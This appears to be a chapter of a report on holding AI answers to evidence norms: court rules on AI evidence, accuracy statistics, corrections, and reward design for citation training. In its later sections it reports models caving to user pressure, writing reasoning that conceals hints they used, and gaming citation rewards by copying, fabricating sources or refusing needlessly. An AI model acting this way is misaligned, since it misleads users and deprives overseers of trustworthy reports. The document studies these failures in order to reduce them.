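Journals also don't always enforce the checklists they endorse. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT with the plans the researchers had registered beforehand. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

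Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines to trials of AI systems, authors should state which version of the algorithm they tested. Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 such trials and found that the median trial reported 90% of the required items. The version was among the items that authors often left out, and without it a doctor can't tell whether the results apply to the product now on sale.

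### The proposed rule on AI output

When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 covers the tool as well. But a party might offer the tool's output without an expert. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition search and report the match without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's four tests to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

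The drafting committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers at the January hearing were sceptical.

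Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one witness said he had found no attempt in case law up to January 2026 to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both sides may be right, because facial recognition is not generative AI, and a defendant who pleads guilty after a facial recognition match may leave no ruling to find.

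Critics also feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule's text would probably encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence, presumably by showing them how to get AI output admitted without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Roth's argument is stronger, since a judge who applies no reliability test will admit more bad evidence than one who applies four.

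The hardest dispute was over whether a court should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to vouch for it. Some commenters said it never should, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

The committee's May 2026 redraft comes close to the stricter view. The party offering AI output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice. The redraft replaces "machine-generated", which most commenters thought too broad, with "artificial intelligence". It defines this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, a definition that seems to include a car's satnav.

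Some AI systems produce results that nobody can explain. Under the redraft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude those results, but an expert can overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it seldom errs. Under the redraft, the expert must satisfy the judge but need not appear before the jury. LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil court rules, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the other side can properly test such evidence at trial with nobody to cross-examine. The committee's partial answer is that judges should consider warning jurors not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

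Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would drop this approach and treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, so that a witness could not repeat ChatGPT's output unless an exception applied (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The objection in Furman's report is that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with a program. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the exceptions to the hearsay rule already admit many statements whose speakers cannot be cross-examined.

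The committee held the redraft back in May to get advice from technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee's 15 October meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). It is unclear what, if anything, the committee decided about Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The senior committee that would have to approve a new version for public comment next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Ontario may act sooner. Its draft text was due in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize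 civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

### Whether overall accuracy can back one answer

A good track record is a reason to believe someone. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened well, though the analysts were a little too cautious. A minister who knew this could reasonably give more weight to the analysts' next forecast.

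Suppose the company behind the flood answer has tested its system on 10,000 questions, and the system got 97% of them right. A user asks why anyone should believe that the Velm's worst earlier flood was in 1974, and the company points to the 97%. The full results might look like this:

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 8,955 | 45 | 99.5% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 745 | 255 | 74.5% |
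| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 97.0% |

The chance of a wrong answer is one in 200 for an easy question and about one in four for a hard one. The headline figure implies one in 33, which is too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. Hard questions make up a tenth of the test but account for 85% of the errors. If a firm of flood engineers asks hard questions half the time, the system will get only 87% of the firm's questions right, even though the system has not changed.

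Calibration may not reveal the problem, because a system that assigned 97% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated on this test.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and each has its own success rate. The 1974 date belongs with all the model's answers, with its answers about history, with its answers about minor rivers, and with its answers about minor rivers given from memory. Goldman's view that a reliable process justifies a belief has the same problem, because someone has to decide how narrowly to describe the process.

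Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrow classes contain few test questions. If the system correctly answered all 20 of the company's test questions about old floods on minor rivers, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 14%. It would have to answer about 300 without a mistake before the company could be fairly sure that the rate was below 1%.

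A federal court in New York had to choose a reference class in the 1990s, when it sentenced Charles Shonubi for smuggling heroin. Officers had caught him at an airport with 427 grams, but nobody knew how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The trial judge estimated the total partly from the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. The appeals court rejected the estimate and demanded specific evidence about Shonubi. The judge could just as well have used smugglers of every nationality, or only those who had made many trips, and each choice might have led to a different sentence.

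Splitting questions into easy and hard also helps a user only if the system can distinguish them before anyone knows the right answer, so the split can't be based on which answers were wrong. A question may be hard if a search finds few pages on the subject, or if the model gives different dates when asked the same question several times. A company could sort its test questions by signs like these and report the accuracy for each group.

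### Validation that fits the question

The explanatory note to the Rule 707 redraft is a good starting point for deciding what evidence would be specific enough. It suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether its training data represent the people involved. It also suggests checking whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the other side has enough information about how it works.

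A method's error rate is more useful when it comes from cases similar to the one in question. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others. An overall error rate would have been little use to a defendant from one of the groups with the most false matches.

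Suitable evidence for the 1974 date would be a test of several hundred questions about past events on little-known rivers. The current version of the model would have to answer them from memory, under its normal settings. The questions should not have appeared with their answers in its training text, and someone outside the company should choose the questions and mark the answers. If the model got 74% right, the company could print that figure beside the date, and most users would probably look the date up.

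Published tests rarely fit this well. The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately difficult, so a model's error rate on them probably overstates how often it is wrong about everyday matters. Results from one task also may not carry over to another, as the citation tests on web research and medical guidelines showed.

### When the model changes

A technician who has checked a breath-alcohol machine can expect it to work much the same way next week, but an AI provider can replace a model overnight, often under the same product name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%. The first version of the paper had used only prime numbers, and on those the score fell from 98% to 2%. The choice of test questions therefore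 strongly affected even the measured effect of the update.

More recent updates have also had mixed effects. For example, guessing increased with Claude Fable 5.1. Changes outside the model, such as a new search engine or different instructions from the provider, can matter as much.

An update can also make a system much worse at hard questions while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a new version is as good as the old one on easy questions, but its accuracy on hard ones falls from 74.5% to 64.5%. Its overall accuracy falls only from 97% to 96%, which a company could easily attribute to chance. Detecting the drop would usually take about 330 questions for each version if all of them were hard, but about 5,300 if they were a random mix.

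A validation result should therefore name the version, settings and date. It should stop counting as evidence for the product once any of these changes in a way that could affect the answers. Repeating the validation would be expensive for a provider that updates its system every few weeks. A cheaper option is to keep a validated version available for users who need one, such as hospitals, and give everyone else the newest version.

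### Reliability instead of citations

If a company could do all this, it might not need citations, just as a calculator doesn't. On a view like Goldman's, a tested error rate would be better evidence than a link. Cited pages often don't support the claims, and most users don't open them. An error rate can also cover answers that have no source, such as the forecast for next year, as long as the company has checked enough earlier forecasts of the same kind.

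An obvious objection is that readers could no longer check individual claims. If a system is 97% accurate, three answers in 100 are wrong, but the user can't tell which ones from that figure. A citation often helps, because the user can see whether the cited page makes the same claim.

Hila (2024) objects in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models pass on information reliably but have no reflective grasp of the reasons for it, and that only such a grasp produces knowledge. Hila argues that people who accept correct answers without understanding them gradually become worse at judging claims, both at work and as citizens. This seems right for a doctor, who has to notice when a patient differs from the ones in the guideline, but it is less convincing for someone who just wants the date of a flood.

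Hila's own standard also allows people to rely on a source when they don't understand the reasons for its claims, as long as they consistently assess how reliable the source is. Looking up an AI system's error rate on the relevant kind of question counts as such an assessment, but trusting the system because it has usually seemed right does not.

Citations are more useful when a system errs more often. If users could spot every error by reading the cited page, they would have to check 200 answers to easy questions to find one mistake, but only about four answers to hard ones. A well-tested system could therefore reasonably omit links for easy questions, such as sums and capital cities. It should keep them for hard questions and for facts that can change after the test. A user could not learn from an accuracy figure that the emergency agency had raised the Velm death toll from 14 to 17, but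 might learn it by following a link to the agency's page.

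## Answering challenges and correcting errors

When the emergency agency raises the Velm death toll, nothing prompts users who already have the old figure to check again. Courts, newsrooms, journals and intelligence agencies have rules that may require someone who makes a claim to answer questions about it, and to tell people if it proves wrong.

### Cross-examination and perjury

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Opposing counsel can ask a witness how good the light was, whom they have talked to since the event, and why they told the police something different. Under US federal law, a witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case can go to prison for up to five years.

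The threat of prison for perjury works only if the questioning is good. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in 1973, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

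Nobody knows how often cross-examination exposes errors in real trials, because the truth is seldom known independently. Cross-examination can also create errors. Zajac and Hayne (2003) questioned five- and six-year-olds in the style of cross-examination about a visit to a police station. Most of the children changed at least one answer, and they changed right answers as well as wrong ones. Jurors can't rely much on a witness's manner either. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which people judged whether someone was lying, and the judgments were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

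### Corrections in newspapers

Newspapers make many errors and correct very few. For *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) sent articles to their sources and asked them to point out any mistakes. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories, compared with 48% in an earlier American study. Only half of the Swiss sources replied, and those who had spotted a mistake may have been more willing to reply. The most common complaints were about misquotation and headlines, where a source and a reporter can honestly disagree.

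Scott Maier, who ran the American study, writes in Nieman Reports that newspapers published corrections for just 23 of the 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors, or just under 2%. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the error. Of the rest, some thought the error was trivial, while others thought a correction would do no good or feared reprisals for complaining.

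Reporting an error did little to get it corrected. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 of the stories, and four of these got a correction (3%). The other 1,090 stories got 19 corrections (1.7%), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Editors can correct more errors if they try. Maier reports that when NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted almost as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The increase presumably came mostly from the policy rather than from more careless reporting, so the number of corrections an organisation publishes depends more on how hard it looks for errors than on how many it makes.

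### Retracted papers

A scientist who doubts a published paper can write to the journal, but Goldacre's team found that journals often decline to print such letters. If the paper is fraudulent or badly wrong, the journal can retract it, which usually means leaving it online with a notice that readers should not rely on it. Retraction is slow, coming almost three years after publication on average in biomedicine (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013).

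Many scientists go on citing papers after they have been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged it. Some of the citing papers were probably finished before the retraction notice appeared, but that can't explain citations many years later. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed citations of one fraudulent trial, of a dietary supplement for lung patients, for 11 years after its retraction. Of the 112 later citations they could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction.

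A scientist who saved a paper before its retraction, or who copies the reference from someone else's list, never sees the retraction notice. A chatbot user who saved an answer is similarly likely to miss a later correction.

### Explaining a changed judgment

A claim can also change without anyone having made a mistake. ODNI's analytic standards require analysts to say whether each major judgment agrees with what they published before, differs from it, or covers a new topic. If a judgment has changed, they must explain what new information or reasoning led to the change, and should avoid stock phrases. A daily crisis report need only mention changes. Under the standards, analysts should also not let earlier judgments constrain them unduly, since having to explain a change might otherwise tempt them to avoid making one.

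For the Velm, an AI system could write: "The agency now reports 17 deaths, up from 14 in the report I cited earlier, because searchers found three more bodies." To do this, the system needs a record of what it told the user before.

### Questioning a model again

A lawyer can question a chatbot for hours without tiring it, and can open a fresh session to ask the same question with one detail changed, whereas a human witness would remember the first time. The objection in Furman's report that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined" is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is stronger if it means that a court could not learn from a chatbot's answers what it learns from a witness's.

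Models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user disagrees. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models a question, then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. They switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
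|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a well-established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, refuted only by combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |

Among the hardest puzzles, models gave in to the user in 35.5% of conversations about those they couldn't solve and 3.5% of conversations about those they solved reliably. When Yang and colleagues set two of the models to maximum reasoning, neither gave in on any puzzle or set of equations. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition.

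A model that changes its answer under pressure therefore often had little basis for its first answer. The 1974 date for the Velm's worst earlier flood is probably closer to the hard puzzles than to the well-established facts, because a model without a search tool cannot easily check it.

UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate science from 15 models, and every model gave way at least sometimes, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. The models may still have held firm most of the time, because that figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 84% of concessions following the first challenge.

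A model that keeps its answer when challenged may still be wrong. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 wrong answers that a small open model had repeated when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. But telling models a plausible wrong answer also changed many of their correct answers. The models Tran tested mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied, so a questioner who didn't already know the truth would have learned little from challenging them.

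Simply challenging a model's answers can make them less accurate overall. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that when challenged, two very small models changed about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, challenging every answer would raise accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter were right to begin with. Larger models do better, but in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

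The best response to a challenge is to look for more evidence. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence containing the right answer, they corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors, compared with at most 12% when the sentence didn't contain the answer. If a user challenges the 1974 date, the system should therefore search for flood records before it apologises or insists that the date is right.

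### Whether a model's explanation is true

A cross-examiner also asks for reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, but it may not match how they reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but analysis of its internal processing showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

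A model's final answer can also stop matching its reasoning under pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that the most common failure in models that reason well was for the written reasoning to stay correct through eight rounds of conversation while the final answer became wrong. A lawyer who saw only the answers would think the reasoning had changed too.

Models seem more likely to disclose a hidden influence when asked about it directly. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions containing hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a note that a usually reliable user believes the answer is B. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes about 99% of the time. He concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

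An agreeable model might also say yes to a leading question, though. Asking the same question of models that had seen no hint would show how often this happens. In a related test, Mehta told models to report any hints before answering, and they appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. But his software counted words such as "hint" and "notice", so it may have counted replies like "I notice no hints" as reports of a hint.

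The provider's records can reveal more than the answer does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open models used words related to a hint in 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers to users. This too was a keyword count, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an investigator should ask for the reasoning as well as the answer. Testing an explanation is still better than trusting it. For example, an investigator could remove the dam company's press release and check whether the system still gives rainfall as the cause.

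An AI system faces no penalty like the one for perjury if it lies in any of these answers. A provider can retrain a model that lies, but this won't help the court that heard the lie, and people disagree about whether it counts as a sanction.

### Different answers on different days

Repeating a question also shows whether a system's answer is stable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and analysed the responses to 22 of them by hand. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, however, models clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some also presented old policies or figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as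 if it applied everywhere.

The Open Data Institute, which tested chatbots on questions about British government services, warns that their answers are highly inconsistent. Someone who gets the wrong rule about a benefit has no reason to ask again, even though the chatbot might answer correctly the next day.

An answer should sometimes change. If the Velm death toll rises, a system that still gives 14 the next day is consistent but out of date. An auditor who scores consistency therefore has to know when the facts changed, and should mark a system down only for changes that new evidence doesn't explain.

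### Why AI errors are hard to correct

A newspaper error appears in one text that every reader can see, and the editor can put a correction on the same page. An AI system gives each user a separate, private answer. If 2,000 people asked about the Velm, perhaps 500 would be given the incorrect 1974 date, in slightly different words. If one of them complained and the company fixed the error, the other 499 would still have the wrong date.

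Fixing the error is also harder than changing a line of text. Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested methods for editing single facts inside a model and found that the methods often failed to update related facts. A model edited to name someone's father, for example, might still fail to name their siblings. If a developer changed 1974 to 1968, the model might still give the old interval when a user asked how many years had passed between the two floods. Retraining costs far more, and adding a note with the right date to the material the system searches works only when the system finds the note.

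Developers sometimes block an answer instead of correcting it. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block the information but couldn't correct it.

A model may not take account of corrections that others have published. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it had published articles about them. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, now an old and small model, to assess 217 articles that had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or problems.

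Users paste an AI system's wrong answers into reports and websites. Even after the company corrects its model, the system may retrieve the same errors from those sites and use them as evidence. Newspapers have a similar problem with news agencies. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 1999 German study by Baerns, which found that newspapers reprinted the few errors in agency stories without correcting them.

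### What a duty to correct would require

European data protection law contains a limited version of such a duty. People can require a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them, and the company must then tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception may excuse a chatbot provider from contacting most users. The duty also covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a wrong date for a flood. A broader duty would need four things, each of which would reduce privacy.

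**Stored answers and sources.** The provider can't find the 500 wrong answers unless it has kept them. It should also store the time, the model version and copies of the pages the system used. The one-year minimum retention period that US intelligence agencies apply to sources that may change would be reasonable here too. Stored conversations can reveal far more about people than copies of public web pages do. An answer that begins "Since you are taking HIV medication" is sensitive even without the question. Stored conversations can also end up in court. In 2025 a judge hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to keep chats that users had deleted. Storing answers apart from names, under a separate key and with a fixed deletion date, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

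Complaints should go to someone who can check the evidence and who gives the person complaining a decision with reasons. Maier's four corrections from 130 complaints show that providing an address for complaints achieves little by itself. People must also be able to complain about answers given to others, because they often learn from someone else that a chatbot has falsely accused them of a crime. The provider then has to confirm who they are, which may mean collecting identity documents. It also has to reject unjustified complaints, such as one the dam company might make about an accurate answer on its gates. A provider that gave way to every complaint would make the same mistake as models that give way when challenged.

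Each entry in a public error log could give the wrong claim, the correction, the evidence, the affected versions and roughly how many answers contained the error. This would help users who have no account, as well as researchers and rival developers. But an entry that repeats a false accusation against a named person spreads it further, so entries should sometimes state only the truth or leave out the name. The log should never quote users' questions. Providers will also worry, with some reason, that journalists will treat the longest log as proof of the worst system, although NPR's experience suggests that it may belong to the company that looks hardest for errors.

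**Notice to affected users.** To send a notice, the provider has to know which user received which answer, so this part of the duty requires the most intrusive records. Alternatively, the provider could publish its corrections in a form that an app can read. The app would compare them with the history saved on the user's device and show any that match, without telling the provider. It would miss some reworded claims and anything the user had deleted. A user who kept no history would have to consult the log.

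Providers should notify users of serious errors, such as a wrong dose, but not trivial ones, such as a misspelt street name, because users who get ten trivial notices a week will ignore the important one. Good attribution also reduces the number of corrections needed. If an answer credits a death toll to a dated report, it needs at most an update when the count rises.

If the 1974 date is wrong, the notice could be short: "We told you on 4 April that the Velm's worst earlier flood was in 1974. Gauge records show it was in 1968." The notice would reach the engineer who asked the question. If the engineer has already put the date in a flood plan, only the engineer can tell the people using the plan.

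## Using evidence norms as training targets

A correction reaches the engineer after the wrong date is already in the flood plan, so a developer would rather train the model to avoid unsupported dates. To do that, the developer has to turn an evidence norm into a score that a computer can calculate for each answer the model gives in training.

### From a rule to a reward

Take the rule that a source must support the claim attached to it. A developer can turn it into a reward in six steps:

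1. The model receives a question and some retrieved pages, and generates several answers, often eight.
2. A program splits each answer into claims, or simply into sentences.
3. The program pairs each claim with the passage it cites.
4. A grader model reads each pair and decides whether the passage supports the claim.
5. A formula combines these verdicts into one score for the answer.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

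A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the results are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all four had scored 0.5, the scores would have provided no training signal. Training also reinforces every sentence in the best answer equally, including any that its citation doesn't support.

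The grader has to use little compute per call. Zhao and colleagues needed about 300,000 grading calls for one training run of a model with only 8 billion parameters.

Rewards for citing evidence date back to at least 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind system that gave a word-for-word quotation with each answer. Human raters judged 33,242 pairs of answers, marking whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. A smaller model learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The best versions gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. The 80% came from a version without reinforcement learning, which generated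 64 answers to each question and showed the one with the highest predicted rating.

GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because a page can support a false claim.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the single rating with three rewards. Their model, LLaMA-2-7B, gained 0.2 points for each expected fact in its answer, each sentence that its citations supported, and each citation that helped support its sentence. It lost 0.2 points for each failure. After training on about 3,000 questions, its average score was higher than that of the ChatGPT of the time on all three main test sets. Attaching each reward to the sentence or citation that earned it nearly always worked better than giving the whole answer one score.

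### A perfect score for a useless answer

Suppose a user asks four things about the Velm: how many people the March flood killed, what caused it, when the worst earlier flood was, and how often the river has reached this level. Here are three possible answers:

- The trivial answer is "The Velm is a river", with a link to the emergency agency's report.
- The full answer covers all four questions with one claim each and has five citations. Four of them support their claims, but the page cited for the 1974 date doesn't mention that year.
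- The barely cited answer makes the same four claims but has only one citation, a good one for the death toll.

The table shows each answer's citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims), citation recall (the share of claims supported by citations) and the share of the user's questions it answers. The last two columns combine these three scores in different ways.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Questions answered | Average of the three | Product of the three |
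|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Full | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Barely cited | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A reward for precision alone gives the trivial answer a perfect score and ranks the full answer last. Adding recall penalizes the barely cited answer but not the trivial one, because recall counts only the claims an answer makes. The trivial answer loses only when the reward also measures usefulness. Even then, averaging the three scores gives it 0.67, although it tells the user nothing, while multiplying them gives it zero.

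One drawback of multiplying is that an honest "I don't know" also scores zero. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore gives refusals a separate score. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to add the reward for good evidence only when the final answer is correct.

Adding up points, as Huang and colleagues do, creates a different loophole. The trivial answer would score −0.4 and the full answer 1.8. But each extra well-cited sentence like "The Velm is a river" would add 0.4, so five of them would more than double the full answer's score without telling the user anything new.

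Measuring usefulness also requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Research datasets often include such lists, but nobody has written one for most questions users ask.

### Copying instead of writing

A model can also score well by repeating its sources. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of the sentences a model copies from the retrieved pages and 90% of those it writes itself. A half-copied answer will score 94% on average, and a fully copied one will score 98%. Pham and colleagues found a gap of this kind in every model they tested. On average, the models' own sentences lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the set of questions.

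They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to maximise the share of supported sentences. They also tried two common remedies, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions refused | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
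| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model scored almost perfectly by writing very little and copying most of it. The drift penalty stopped the extra copying, but the model refused more than twice as many questions as before. With the copying penalty, it refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. It also produced many more empty sentences, which need no evidence beyond the question itself, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

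Pham and colleagues' method, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if less than half of it is copied, the retrieved pages support it, and the question alone does not. Training compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group of answers, so a bad sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The trained models scored lower on the original reward than models trained with the drift penalty (90.6% against 92.7%), so a higher reward did not mean better answers.

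The method made the models refuse less often, even when the retrieved pages didn't contain an answer, and in those cases a grader preferred the original model's refusal. The test for copying checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase passes.

Discouraging copying seems to conflict with putting a word-for-word quotation beside each claim. A developer could have the model mark its quotations and could then score only the sentences the model wrote itself.

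### Other ways to win the reward

A model can cite every page it retrieved to make sure the right one is included. *To Answer or to Abstain* calls this "citation hacking" and deducts points for irrelevant citations.

A model can also cite only the pages that support its answer. GopherCite's reward model was given the chosen quotation but not the rest of the document, so it could not detect a retraction in the next paragraph. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes selected misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources. To catch selective citation, a grader has to read the pages that the model retrieved but didn't cite, which adds work to each score.

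If the grader never checks whether sources exist, a model can score as well by inventing one as by finding one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that training had encouraged models to invent sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others had been through later stages of training.

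Overall, the later training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made the trained models fabricate far more and the base models fabricate less. The difference between these two changes was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

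Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It ranked the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But a model that has learned to follow instructions may produce references on request whether or not it knows any, which could explain the same results. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

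### How accurate the grader has to be

Any consistent mistake by a grader lets the model score well without meeting the norm. Leung and colleagues tested eight graders whose prices differed by a factor of 49, and found that price didn't predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, was the best at judging whether a cited page was on the right topic.

The graders rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the claims with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Leung and colleagues warn that a grader this strict may teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little, while a lenient one will reward bad citations. They didn't train a model to find out, and all their test claims came from a single long report.

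A grader's random mistakes do less damage than consistent ones, because supported claims still score higher on average. But if the grader always rejects claims that take a little arithmetic to verify, the model will learn not to do arithmetic, even when the result would be useful to the reader.

A test on a fixed set of claims also can't show how reliable a grader will be once training starts pushing a model towards answers that the grader misjudges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this by training Qwen2.5-7B four times, each with a different grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers. According to Leung and colleagues, improvements measured by the weak graders did not carry over to the panel's scores.

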